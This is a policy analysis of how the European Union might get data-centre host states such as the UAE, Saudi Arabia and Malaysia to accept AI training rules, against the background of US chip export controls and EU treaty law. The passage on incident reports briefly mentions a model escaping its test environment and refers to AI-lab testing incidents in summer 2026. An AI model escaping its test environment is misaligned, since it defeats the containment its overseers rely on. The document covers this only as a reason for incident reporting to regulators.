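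The two Emirati companies will lose their place on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies first. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) adds that they could apply for a new approval instead. If G42, the builder of Stargate UAE, becomes American, Washington could claim authority over it because of its nationality as well as its chips. The Emirati government would still have authority over the site, but any promise it made to the Union about G42 would concern an American company.

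These terms reward a political relationship. Reuters' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* reports that the Commerce Department cited the UAE's help against Iran and more than one trillion dollars of Emirati investment in the United States. The UAE joined a group of favoured countries and is the only member outside the multilateral regimes through which governments coordinate export controls. Saudi Arabia, which struck its deal in the same month, is not in the group.

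Early in 2026 the administration considered turning this approach into a general rule. The draft, as Tom's Hardware describes it, set terms by the size of the order:

- **Up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs:** a faster approval.
- **Medium-sized orders:** clearance before applying for a licence, disclosure of the operator's business, and on-site inspections by American officials.
- **200,000 GPUs or more for one company in one country:** talks between governments, security assurances, and investment in American AI infrastructure.

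The Reuters account in CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* differs slightly. In that account, the largest buyers would have had to offer either investment or security guarantees, and foreign companies wanting up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their governments. Eastland (2026), in *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits*, also mentions agreements between governments as a factor in approvals.

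The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March, which a former official attributed to disagreement within the administration. The inspections were the term closest to what a bloc would want, but the draft is weak evidence that hosts would agree to them, because no host ever had to accept or reject them.

### The rule of November 2026

The interim final rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. The new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing limits through data centres in third countries, according to BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

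In a hypothetical example of the rule, a Malaysian operator near Kuala Lumpur orders 2,000 H100 chips, and one of its customers is the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company.

The rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which advanced chips need a licence, because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. BIS reviews applications case by case, considering how well the host's export controls work and how far the host cooperates with American enforcement. A Malaysian company's application therefore depends partly on how BIS judges the Malaysian government.

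The seller would not need this licence if the recipient were an American company or its subsidiary. It would instead file a monthly report listing the parties, their parent companies, the product, its quantity and its computing power. The first reports are due on 1 December 2026, and the Commerce Department can add more countries, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

The second control depends on the operator's customers and applies to data centres in every foreign country, including those in the Union. The seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre provides, or will provide, listed-country companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power in American export rules. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates this as 758 H100 chips. The limit applies to the computing power that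 these customers can use, whatever the size of the site, so a site with 100,000 chips and no such customers does not exceed it.

Linked data centres count together. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) defines these as separate sites whose physical or digital connections let them work as a single pool. If the Malaysian operator gives the Chinese subsidiary 400 H100s near Kuala Lumpur and another 400 at a linked site in Johor, the total is over the limit. It is less clear how to count several customers. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes one combined total for listed-country companies, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises tracking compute for each customer group.

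The Singapore subsidiary counts because its parent is Chinese. A wholly Singaporean company could also count if it used the chips to train models for a Chinese company, or supplied models to one. To show that it did not know of such a customer, the seller must obtain information about the operator's customer checks, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the operator does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. The operator may have no direct obligation to BIS at that point, but it will not get the chips if it keeps its customers secret.

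The duties continue after delivery. The seller must tell the operator that certain later uses need permission. An operator that starts with only Malaysian customers and later rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company must itself get a licence from BIS. Data centres that already served listed-country companies above the limit have 90 days from 19 November 2026 to get a licence, which gives them until 17 February 2027.

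BIS also announced a broader reading of a 2023 rule on chips "for" a listed-country company, saying the rule has always covered sites where such a company uses more than half of the computing power. The two controls cover different sites. A small data centre that rents all of its 500 H100s to a Chinese company is under 12 million TPP but falls under the older rule. At a site with 100,000 of the B200 GPUs used in Nvidia's GB200 systems, 334 chips, about a third of one percent of the total, are enough to pass the new limit. Companies that read the 2023 rule more narrowly may already have broken it, and BIS encourages them to report themselves.

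The rule exempts computing power that customers use only for systems that recommend products or content, though sellers must report it. The rule does not specify what happens to a data centre that applies for a licence within the 90 days and does not get one.

The result is a different set of terms for each host:

| Host state | Licence for advanced chips | Exceptions and review |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Yes | No licence for the approved list; approval presumed for others |
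| Saudi Arabia | Yes | Approval presumed |
| Malaysia and Brazil | Yes, since November 2026 | Case by case; no licence for American companies that meet the reporting terms |
| India and Norway | No | Only the controls on listed-country customers and companies |

### What 12 million TPP can train

American rules limit how fast a customer can compute, while the Union's 10^25 FLOP threshold applies to the total amount a developer has computed. Comparing them requires converting TPP into operations per second and multiplying by time.

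TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 990 × 16 gives roughly its official TPP of 15,832. A total of 12 million TPP is therefore 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17. That equals 750 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, which is slightly faster than an H100.

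At a more realistic 40 percent use, the chips perform 3 × 10^17 operations a second. They would reach the European threshold in 10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) = 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, or nearly 13 months. At 60 percent use they would take about eight and a half months, and at 30 percent about 17.

A training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would take more than five years at 40 percent use. A Chinese developer that stays under the limit can therefore adapt an existing model, run it for users or train a small one, but it can't train one of the largest models in a useful time. It could rent from several unconnected operators, but combining their chips in a single run would probably make the data centres linked.

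The American limit is strict by European standards, since a customer would exceed it long before a typical large training run reached 10^25 FLOP. But it covers only customers connected to listed countries, so it would not apply to a Japanese or Canadian developer renting 50,000 chips at the same site.

### Customer checks without safety rules

A government that controls supply can secure customer checks in many host states at once, and Washington demanded them without a treaty. It is too early to know how well the checks work, because the rule is only weeks old and the first deadline for existing data centres is in February. Operators may miss a customer that hides its owners behind several companies.

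The checks in the American rule are meant to deny chips and computing power to companies from listed countries, which is a different purpose from the Union's. The rule does not require anyone to assess a model's risks, test it, or report an accident during training. A French developer with no link to a listed country could train a model in Malaysia that gives detailed help with biological weapons, and the rule would impose no requirements on it. A Chinese developer's data centre would still need a licence above the limit, even if the developer had excellent safety practices.

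Some American terms are closer to development rules. Covington describes a May 2025 policy under which a seller may need a licence if it knows that its chips will be used to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in a listed country. A rule on certain chip sales to China, scheduled for publication in January (Federal Register, 2026), requires the buyer to show sufficient security procedures. Neither measure requires the developer to take care in building the model.

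### Would European terms conflict with the American ones?

The Union could add most of its terms to the American ones. A host could require operators to report large training runs and developers to test their models without breaking any American rule. The Union would ask about all developers, not only the ones BIS asks about.

The Union could also build on the American checks. A Malaysian operator that wants American chips must now identify its customers and their owners, and work out how much capacity each customer uses across the operator's sites. To estimate the size of a training run, it would only need to record how long and how heavily the customer used the chips as well. A customer would need about 51 million TPP, or some 3,250 H100s, to reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40 percent use. A host could require operators to report any customer above that capacity, in the same units they already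 use for BIS.

The Union has no right to the information that operators collect for the American rule. The host would have to require operators to share it with a European regulator too, or collect it itself and pass it on. The host would also need its own law, because any duties to the Union that depended on the American rule would end if Washington dropped it. Washington announced one worldwide system in January 2025, abandoned it in May, considered another in early 2026 and issued a third set of rules in November.

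Conflict is most likely over Chinese developers. If the Union offered to treat a Malaysian data centre as compliant because its customers, including Chinese ones, followed European rules, the operator might want to rent them more capacity, but it would still need an American licence to exceed the limit. The Union also could not promise the host more American chips in return, since Washington decides who gets them.

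The American rule also makes a deal with Malaysia less useful as a way to reach Chinese developers. If the rule works, fewer of them will train large models there, and some will move their work to China, where the Union has even less influence.

The host might also worry about how Washington would react. BIS can consider Malaysia's cooperation when it reviews a licence, but has not explained in detail how it will weigh that cooperation. A Malaysian official might therefore consult Washington before signing anything that gives Europeans access to data centres full of American chips, so the Union should probably talk to Washington first.

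### Europe depends on the same supply

The Union's own data centres are subject to the November rule. Katten says European projects can still buy American hardware for ordinary customers, but a large cluster for a single customer or a tenant under Chinese control could trigger the licence requirement. An operator in Frankfurt has to explain its customer checks to its chip supplier, just as one in Johor does. The Union would be asking hosts to accept its rules while it accepts American ones for its own data centres.

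Europe depends on the United States for AI models as well as chips. European governments were reminded of this in June 2026, when they saw access to leading American models withdrawn. A data centre can keep using its installed chips if a supplier stops selling, but a customer that uses a model on someone else's servers can lose access at once. European governments therefore have a reason to want computing power and models that nobody outside Europe can cut off, and to avoid a dispute with Washington until they have them.

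### Chip-making equipment as leverage

Europe's strongest position in the chip supply chain is ASML's monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines. In principle, the European Union could copy the American method and set conditions on any chip made with a European machine, wherever the chip ends up.

Europe is further up the supply chain from the data centre than the United States is. BIS regulates the sale of the chip or server, so it can act against the seller and withhold the next shipment from a particular operator. ASML sells machines to a factory in Taiwan, which makes chips for an American designer, whose customers build them into servers for an operator in Malaysia. If the Malaysian operator refused to report a training run, the Union could threaten only the factory, which would have done nothing wrong and makes chips that Europe needs.

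A threat would work slowly too. The factories already have their machines, so a refusal to sell new ones would limit the chip supply only later. Refusing spare parts or repairs would work faster, but it would affect all the factories' customers, including hosts that had signed an agreement with the Union.

The Union would also struggle to use this power as a bloc. The Dutch government decides whether to license ASML's exports, so the Commission could not offer or withhold the machines in a negotiation without Dutch agreement. The United States also has a say over some sales because the machines contain American parts.

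ASML probably gives Europe more leverage over Washington than over the hosts, because American chip designers depend on factories that use its machines. The Union could use that leverage to ask Washington not to penalise hosts that accept European terms, or to let operators share their customer records with European regulators. It would have to ask carefully, since it buys most of its chips from American companies.

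## Deciding what to ask for and what to offer

Accepting European rules burdens a host government, so the Union has to decide which requests are worth making concessions for. Seven requests are plausible, and each would fill a gap in the Union's AI Act. They are listed below from least to most burdensome for the host, but this order is a judgement because nobody has measured the burdens.

| Request to the host | Gap in the Union's own law |
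|---|---|
| Keep a register of large clusters | The Commission has no list of the foreign sites where a developer could train a large model |
| Identify the customers | The Act puts no duties on companies that only rent out machines |
| Give notice of large training runs | A developer with no plans to sell in Europe does not have to notify anyone |
| Set security standards | The Act's security duty binds the developer, not the operator, and only if the developer sells in Europe |
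| Report incidents | The Act excludes development and testing before a model reaches the market |
| Admit inspectors | The Commission can test a model but cannot enter a data centre abroad |
| Halt a run on request | The Commission can take a model off the market but cannot stop its training |

### What each request would cost a host

A host may want, for its own purposes, a register that records each large site's operator, location and chips. On 1 December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He has asked Washington for the buyers' names, according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. In November he announced a law that would make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. Malaysia has approved 117 data centre projects, of which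 55 are running, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026).

Malaysia's register would not give the Union everything it needs. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that Johari later said operators would only have to declare GPUs that fall under American export controls. A large cluster of Huawei chips could be missing. The power figures would not reliably reveal it, because electricity use alone is not enough to work out the number of chips at a site. The Union would need to ask for all chips to be declared above a certain total computing power, whoever made them.

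The same register would be riskier in the Gulf, where attackers could use it to choose targets. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces published a video with a map that claimed to show the site of Stargate UAE. The location was not public at the time, but two people later confirmed it, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Data centres are easy to find on Google Maps, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment points out, but a register would also show which buildings hold the most valuable machines. The Emirati government would therefore probably want to keep the full version to itself.

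Identifying customers should add little work for operators that buy American chips, since the November rule already makes them check who owns their customers. Sharing the names is harder. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told Malaysian reporters that most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients. Colocation operators, which provide the building and power while customers install their own machines, may not know who ultimately uses the chips. Tan wants a confidential reporting channel. The Union could accept one in which the Malaysian ministry keeps all the names and passes on only those of customers with enough capacity to train a very large model.

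A notice of a training run reveals what a customer is about to build, as well as the customer's name. A developer might worry that the information would reach its European competitors. Developers that don't plan to sell in Europe have the most to lose. They gain nothing from the notice and can usually train somewhere else, so this is probably the first request that would lose a host much business. The host could reduce the loss by asking only for the developer's name, the start date and the planned number of operations, and not for the model's design.

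Security standards are harder to rank. For a data centre in the Gulf, the fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers alone cost 5 to 20 million dollars, and advanced security can take up to 5 percent of construction costs, according to consultants cited in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). Gulf hosts have reason to spend much of this anyway. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the Emirati government's head of cyber security, said in November that builders must secure data centres "as sovereign assets from the first design drawing", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). But the air defences and underground halls in Emirati plans protect against missiles, while the Union also cares about theft of a model's files, which an employee with a password could carry out. Al Kuwaiti also mentions outside companies with remote access, which is closer to the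 European concern.

Incident reports would cover events such as the theft of a model or its escape from a test environment. They would have helped the Commission after the OpenAI and Anthropic testing incidents of summer 2026. A host that reports honestly may look less safe than a neighbour that reports nothing, and the developers involved may fear lawsuits. In a war, a prompt report of a failed cooling system would also help the enemy. The host could delay such reports or leave out the location, and they would keep most of their value to a safety regulator.

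Accepting foreign inspectors is a bigger step, but the UAE has already accepted something similar. BIS keeps an export control officer in the country who works with the Emirati authorities to stop smuggling. June Park, a political economist quoted by EnterpriseAM, thinks this may be one reason Washington trusts the UAE more than Saudi Arabia. The Emirati government accepted the officer as part of a relationship that brings it chips, and the Union has nothing comparable to offer. The Union would have a better chance if it asked for local inspectors and European observers.

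The duty to halt a run would cost the most. A data centre that earns 1 billion euros a year would lose about 82 million in revenue if it had to stop all work for 30 days, and it would still have to pay for the building and the chips. Its customers would want compensation, and some would choose a host whose government had made no such promise. The Union could limit the duty to emergencies, such as a stolen model, and leave the decision to the host. That promise would be easier to get but weaker, because the host could always refuse.

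### What the Union can offer

**Customers** are the best offer for the Gulf. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have to fill their new data centres to make them profitable, but American terms restrict whom they can serve. In *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI* (Arab Gulf States Institute), Jesse Marks argues that European AI companies suit them well. These companies already work with American technology and can rent many GPUs without raising the security concerns that Chinese customers do. Tahir Gok, a data centre consultant, doubts that the war is the Gulf's main problem. He told EnterpriseAM that foreign firms are waiting to see whether the region can attract enough customers (*Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure*, 2026).

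The Commission cannot order a company in Lyon to rent machines in Abu Dhabi. It can make renting easier by removing legal doubts, and companies will then decide based on price and risk. Companies might also have come without an agreement. Saudi Arabia was already marketing a planned five-billion-dollar data centre zone on the Red Sea to European companies in 2025, according to *Trump’s AI thaw*, an analysis from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations.

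**Investment** mostly flows from host states into the Union. In June 2026 the Emirati fund MGX, the French public bank Bpifrance and the French developer Mistral announced plans to expand a French data centre project to as much as three gigawatts. In September the UAE announced a 40-billion-euro package for Germany, including about one gigawatt of data centres. The Union can offer these investors quick and predictable approval, although national governments control many of the permits. European money might matter more to a poorer host than to Malaysia, which has attracted nearly 100 billion dollars of data centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

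The Union has most to offer on **trade terms**, because it negotiates trade as one. It is the second-largest trading partner of the six Gulf states of the GCC, and its trade with them was worth 165.6 billion euros in 2025 (Report, *Second EU-GCC summit postponed over Middle East security concerns*, 2026). In October a joint statement called for a renewed focus on a free trade agreement (Arab News, *EU-GCC*, 2026). A summit planned for 24 October in Riyadh would have covered trade, AI and digital infrastructure (Laouta, *Riyadh summit puts Gulf-Europe investment in AI and technology in focus*, 2026). The Union postponed it without giving a reason or a new date, while Houthi attacks on Saudi Arabia were increasing (Reuters, *EU and Gulf states postpone summit due in Saudi Arabia*, 2026).

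Trade concessions are awkward to offer in exchange for AI rules, even when the talks go well. A free trade agreement with the whole GCC would lower tariffs for Qatar and Kuwait too, whether or not they accepted any terms on data centres. European trade officials also want other things from the Gulf, starting with reliable energy, and may not want to use their influence to get training notices.

**Data-transfer rights** would let companies send Europeans' personal data to a host with less legal work. They would mainly attract customers such as banks and hospitals, which store data or run finished models, and they matter less for training on public text. ECFR proposes a narrower version, in which European companies that use Gulf computing power would rent space in "data embassies", buildings on Gulf soil under European jurisdiction. Estonia has kept copies of government databases at a similar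 site in Luxembourg since 2019, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter it without Estonian permission.

A data embassy would give the Union its inspection rights without a dispute over every other site in the country. But it would cover only customers who chose to be there, so a developer that wanted to avoid European rules could train its model at another site in the country.

Public procurement could work in a similar way, with European public bodies accepting bids that rely on foreign data centres if the host state has signed the agreement. But many European governments want data centres that nobody abroad can switch off, and ECFR's first recommendation is that the Union build such infrastructure for itself. The offer is also worth little to Norway, whose companies already have access to European public contracts through the European Economic Area.

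**Research partnerships** cost little and are unlikely to change a government's mind by themselves, but they could help with less demanding requests. A Malaysian ministry that doesn't know who imports the country's chips might welcome European engineers and software for its register, and the Union would get a better register in return.

### The hosts' other options

The UAE has the least reason to hurry. Its approved companies can buy American chips without a licence, and Microsoft said in September that it would invest more than 10 billion dollars in Gulf technology by 2030. But the approval for G42 and Core42 is temporary, and the Emirati government will probably avoid any promise that could complicate their status until Washington has settled it. Saudi Arabia has a licence that Washington can revoke for a particular product or user. This may make Riyadh keener on a second partner, but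 it needs one that sells advanced chips.

China is another option, though a shrinking one. In November 2025 ECFR described the Gulf states as trying to become neutral ground where American, Chinese and European companies could all work, and Alibaba had just opened its second data centre in Dubai. But the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips, and the November rule now limits what any host can rent to Chinese customers. Malaysia also has to consider Washington's threat to restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, reported by The Vanguard USA (2026). If Malaysian operators lose Chinese customers, European ones become more valuable to them.

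#### The attacks on Gulf data centres

The Iranian strikes of March 2026 damaged an Amazon data centre in Bahrain as well as the two in the UAE. Amazon had still not fully restored service in September and said some customers' data was lost for good. By then, Iran's Revolutionary Guards had publicly named 18 companies, including G42, as possible targets. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament warned governments in the region against giving land, energy or money to AI companies that help Iran's enemies.

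The war's clearest effect so far is on insurance. Cover against political violence now costs up to 20 times as much as before the war, according to the Greek newspaper *Oikonomikos Tachydromos* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times. It gives the example of two data centres in Dammam, Saudi Arabia, that serve Google. The French bank Natixis asked their developer to buy extra cover before it would refinance them. The premium was several percent of the insured value, compared with less than 1 percent before the war. An insurance broker said a project that could get 250 million dollars of war cover last year now struggles to find more than 50 million.

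Analysts told EnterpriseAM that work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf had continued without any broad stoppage, although Gok has heard from several developers whose boards are now more cautious about new commitments. Egypt hopes to take some of the business, and two Egyptian companies have committed $400 million in initial capital to data centres.

The war increases the Gulf states' need for new customers, which should help the Union, but it also makes European companies less willing to go there. Training may suffer less than other work because a developer can save copies of a half-trained model in another country and resume there after an attack, while a bank whose payment system fails needs it back within minutes. The Gulf governments probably want air defence most at the moment, and the Commission has none to offer.

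#### Europe as a competitor

The Commission wants to at least triple the Union's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The Union would therefore be promising customers to the hosts while building data centres to keep those customers in Europe. Mistral is one of the European developers most likely to need a very large cluster, and it will have priority access to computing power at the French sites that MGX, an Emirati fund, is helping to pay for. MGX earns money whether Mistral uses data centres in France or Abu Dhabi, but the data centres in Abu Dhabi earn nothing when Mistral uses the French ones.

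The offer still has value, because new European capacity will take years to build and Gulf energy is cheap. An agreement covering those years could bring the hosts real business, as long as the Union did not promise that the business would last.

### When a host should accept

A host gains from an agreement if the offer is worth more than the cost of complying plus the profit it expects to lose on customers who leave. Suppose a host has one large operator with annual revenue of 1,000 million euros and a profit margin of 20 percent. The host expects all seven requests together to drive away 15 percent of the operator's business and cost 10 million euros a year to carry out.

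- Lost revenue: 15% of 1,000 million = 150 million
- Lost profit: 20% of 150 million = 30 million
- Compliance: 10 million
- **The offer must be worth more than 40 million a year**

If the Union offers new customers instead of money, those customers have to bring in more than 200 million euros of new revenue a year, since 20 percent of 200 million is 40 million. That is more than the 150 million the operator lost, because the new revenue also has to cover the cost of compliance.

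The size of the offer depends heavily on the operator's margin. The calculation assumes that the operator saves the full cost of serving customers who leave, but a data centre has already paid for its building and chips. Suppose it saves only 30 percent of that cost. Serving the customers cost 120 million, so the operator saves 36 million and loses 150 − 36 = 114 million. Once compliance costs are included, the offer must be worth more than 124 million a year, about three times as much as before. New customers also become more valuable, because they fill machines that would otherwise stand idle. Every 100 million of new revenue adds 76 million of profit, so about 163 million of new revenue would be enough. It would then be much cheaper for the Union to offer customers than money.

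If the operator has a waiting list, it can replace the customers who leave, and the offer only has to cover the 10 million for compliance. If a small package of a register and customer checks cost 3 million and drove away 1 percent of the business, the host would lose 5 million in all at the original margin. The Union should therefore price each request separately, so that it doesn't spend its whole offer on a package in which one demanding item, such as the duty to halt, causes most of the loss.

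The host will also discount an offer it does not trust. If it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the Union will deliver a benefit worth 60 million a year, it should value that benefit at 36 million a year and refuse the full package. This is a particular problem for benefits that the Union can withdraw on its own.

Finally, the government signs the agreement, but the operator loses the business. In the UAE the two are closely linked, because Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. In Malaysia many operators are foreign. The government would count taxes, jobs and electricity sales, so new customers for an American operator in Johor might matter little to the ministry that has to pass the law.

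These figures are invented, but the Dammam case gives an idea of their size. If a Gulf operator insured 1 billion euros of property and its premium rose from 1 percent to 3 percent of that value, it would pay an extra 20 million euros a year, twice the compliance cost in the example. Some Gulf operators have absorbed increases of this kind and kept building, so the cost of compliance alone is unlikely to stop them, though losing customers might.

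### The hosts' objections and the Union's replies

The hosts' first objection is sovereignty. Governments that call their data centres sovereign assets will not want Brussels officials to know what runs in them, much less to stop it. The objection has some force even among friendly states. Marks calls it "a big ask" for one state to run sensitive work on another's territory and keep the host from seeing it. The Union would be asking for nearly the reverse, to see what runs on machines in another country.

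The Union can reply that a dangerous model trained in Abu Dhabi could harm people in Europe, and that the host remains free to refuse. The Union can also let the host's own authorities collect the information and carry out the inspections. This approach works well for the register and customer checks but poorly for the duty to halt, where the Union needs the host to act even when the host disagrees.

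Hosts can also ask what the Union would accept in return. Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, expects that whether governments let their own data move abroad "will depend on the reciprocity". An Emirati negotiator might ask for the right to inspect the French sites that Emirati money is funding, or for notice of large training runs in Germany. The Union could not currently offer the second, because the AI Act doesn't require data centres to report such runs. It would therefore be asking Malaysia to impose duties on operators that European operators do not have.

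This is the hosts' best argument, and the only good answer to it is for the Union to change its own law first. It could require European operators to report large clusters and training runs, then offer to exchange those reports with any host that did the same. A host would learn about models trained in Europe that could affect its own people, and the Union would lose little by sharing the reports with a government it trusted.

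The third complaint is that rich blocs export their rules to countries that had no say in them. Malaysia had no vote when the Union chose 10^25 FLOP as its threshold, and the Commission can change the number without asking Malaysia. Parts of the Act also clash with what the hosts want. ECFR notes that the Act bans real-time biometric surveillance for mass monitoring of the public, which Gulf governments consider essential for security, and that its heavy compliance rules conflict with their wish to build quickly. A sceptical host could add that rules that raise costs abroad help the data centres Europe wants to build at home.

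Basing development rules on the Act seems a mistake, although ECFR recommends it as a shared basis for cooperation with the Gulf. None of the seven requests depends on the Act's surveillance rules, and a host that copied the whole Act would still impose no duties on its data centre operators. The Union would do better to leave the Act out of the negotiation, ask for the few things it needs, and give each host a say before any threshold in the agreement changes.

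### Signs of a bad bargain

The most common mistake is to accept a promise that only repeats what the host already does or plans to do. Suppose the Union offered Malaysia easier data transfers in return for a register of GPUs under American controls. Malaysia already intends to create that register. It also has the Strategic Trade Act of 2010 and, since July 2025, extra requirements for exporting American AI chips. The Union would gain nothing new. It should compare the draft agreement with the host's laws and pending bills, and offer concessions only for commitments that go beyond them, such as coverage of other chips, notices of training runs, or a copy of the register for the AI Office.

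The Union could also offer things that are already happening as if they were concessions. It could present European companies that already rent in the Gulf as a benefit of the agreement, or offer to welcome investments that France and Germany have already welcomed. A careful host will ask whether these things would happen even if it did not sign.

Timing can also spoil a bargain. Malaysia's digital ministry expects its data centre bill to reach Parliament in 2027, if the government approves it. If European benefits began at signature, Malaysia could receive them for a year or more before any operator had to report anything, and the bill might still fail. The benefits should start when the law takes effect. The host also needs protection, because a law is hard to repeal and the Union might withdraw a benefit quickly. It could ask for its duties to lapse if that happens.

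The Union should be wary of promises about things that a host doesn't control, such as how G42 will behave once it becomes an American company. It should also read any exemptions closely. Emirati officials are considering whether to put facilities with the most sensitive data inside mountains. An exemption for military sites would be reasonable, but one for "critical national infrastructure" would be too broad, because the head of Emirati cyber security already uses that phrase for data centres in general.

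## Bilateral deals and one-sided recognition

Once the Union knows what it wants from a host and what it can give in return, it has to choose a legal form. When it deals with one host at a time, it has four options. It can sign a non-binding memorandum, add a chapter on AI to a wider trade or strategic agreement, conclude a separate treaty, or adopt a recognition decision, which is a unilateral declaration that the host's rules are good enough to qualify for a benefit.

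The times in the table are rough and come from precedents, nearly all in fields other than AI.

| Form | Time needed | Binding force | Who acts for the Union | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum or digital partnership | Months | None | The Commission, with the Council's approval | Either side stops taking part |
| AI chapter in a wider agreement | One year to twenty | Depends on the wording | The Council and Parliament, sometimes every member state | Notice, normally for the whole agreement |
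| Separate treaty | Two years or more | Full | The same | Notice, often six to twelve months |
| Recognition decision | About two years | Binds the Union's authorities until repeal; the host owes nothing | The Commission, if a Union law empowers it | The Commission repeals it or the Court annuls it |

### Who may sign for the Union

The Union can make treaties only where its members have given it the power. Article 207 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) gives it sole charge of trade policy, so Germany cannot negotiate its own tariff agreement with the UAE. Ministers from the two countries signed a declaration in September 2026 supporting the Union's trade talks with the UAE, according to WAM's *Germany reaffirms support for advancing UAE–EU Comprehensive Economic Partnership Agreement* (2026).

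An agreement on training runs would mostly concern safety, so the Union would probably rely on Article 216. This article lets it conclude an agreement when one of its laws provides for that, when it needs the agreement to reach an objective of the EU treaties, or when the agreement could affect its existing rules. In that last case, member states cannot sign one on their own. A treaty that made Malaysia's register count as proof of a developer's compute would affect the AI Act, so the Union could probably sign it alone. Its power is less clear for models that nobody sells in Europe, because the Act does not cover them.

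Under Article 218, the Commission asks the Council, where the members' governments sit, for permission to negotiate. The Commission conducts the talks, and the Council signs the agreement. Parliament must consent if the agreement covers a field in which it makes laws jointly with the Council, as it does for AI. The Council normally decides by qualified majority, which takes 55 percent of the members with 65 percent of the population. Association agreements under Article 217 require unanimity, but they are meant for close and lasting ties and would be excessive for a register of chips.

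Some agreements also cover matters that the members have kept for themselves. The members sign these mixed agreements alongside the Union, and each ratifies the text under its own constitution, which can take years. The Union and Canada signed their trade agreement in October 2016, after the Belgian region of Wallonia had delayed it, and eight years later about ten members had still not ratified it. Most of the agreement has nonetheless applied since 2017, because Article 218 allows the Council to apply a text provisionally.

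The Union can avoid some of this delay by splitting an agreement. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that the Union could conclude most of its trade agreement with Singapore on its own, but not the parts on portfolio investment and on disputes between investors and states. The Union moved investment protection into a second agreement, and the trade agreement took effect in November 2019 without needing approval from national parliaments.

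The same approach could work for the seven requests to hosts. The register, customer checks and training notices could go into a text that the Union signs alone. Any terms on military sites or spying would need the members' signatures too, since the Union's treaties leave national security to each of them. The Union would have a stronger claim to sign without the members if it first adopted common rules requiring its own data centres to report large clusters and training runs.

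### Memorandums and digital partnerships

Governments can agree on a memorandum quickly because nobody has to ratify it, but the European Commission still needs the Council's approval to sign one. In 2016 the EU Court of Justice annulled a Commission decision to sign a non-binding text with Switzerland, about Swiss payments to newer member states, because the Council had not approved it.

*How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race* (Blablová, Němečková and colleagues, 2026) maps AI cooperation between Europe and twelve partners. The EU works on AI with Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada through digital partnerships signed between May 2022 and November 2023. It has held its AI talks with India in a Trade and Technology Council since 2022. None of the six host states has a digital partnership, although Malaysia and the UAE are among the twelve partners.

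The four partnerships are political commitments to exchange views and work together. None of them imposes development rules on companies, and none could, because they have no legal force. A partnership like this could still commit two governments to write similar laws, but neither could enforce that promise.

A memorandum can also fall out of use without formally ending. The Union and the United States launched their own Trade and Technology Council in 2021, which Blablová and colleagues describe as no longer active. Neither side needed to give notice, and no court could have ordered the other to resume talks. In April 2026 the Commission said it was talking to Washington about a new dialogue.

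Individual member states also sign agreements. Blablová and colleagues found that France, Germany and Poland were the most active, and that India, the UAE and Canada had signed the most agreements with individual members. In their summary, they describe agreements on data centres, research, investment and government cooperation, and mention no duty on developers during training. They also warn that control over Europe's new data centres depends on the terms each member negotiates, because foreign investors finance and often build the sites.

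These national deals weaken the Union's position. The UAE can already get permits and partners for its investments from Paris or Berlin, so the Commission has less to offer. Member states could agree to put one standard clause into each new investment deal, for example a promise to report large training runs at the investor's data centres at home. That would not require a treaty, but the most active governments would have to accept that a partner might refuse and invest elsewhere.

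A memorandum suits the least demanding requests, such as a summary of Malaysia's register. It might also show, with little effort, whether officials on both sides reply to each other before anyone drafts a treaty.

### A chapter in a wider agreement

The Union is negotiating a free trade agreement and a Strategic Partnership Agreement with the UAE, both separate from its plans for a deal with the whole GCC. Negotiations on the partnership agreement began in December 2025, and Blablová and colleagues list AI as one of its areas of cooperation. Lucie Berger, the Union's envoy in Abu Dhabi, said the trade talks had gone through six rounds in a year and both sides hoped to finish by the end of 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pursues first Gulf trade deal despite Hormuz conflict disruptions*. She said earlier European trade deals had taken 10 to 20 years, with one or two rounds a year.

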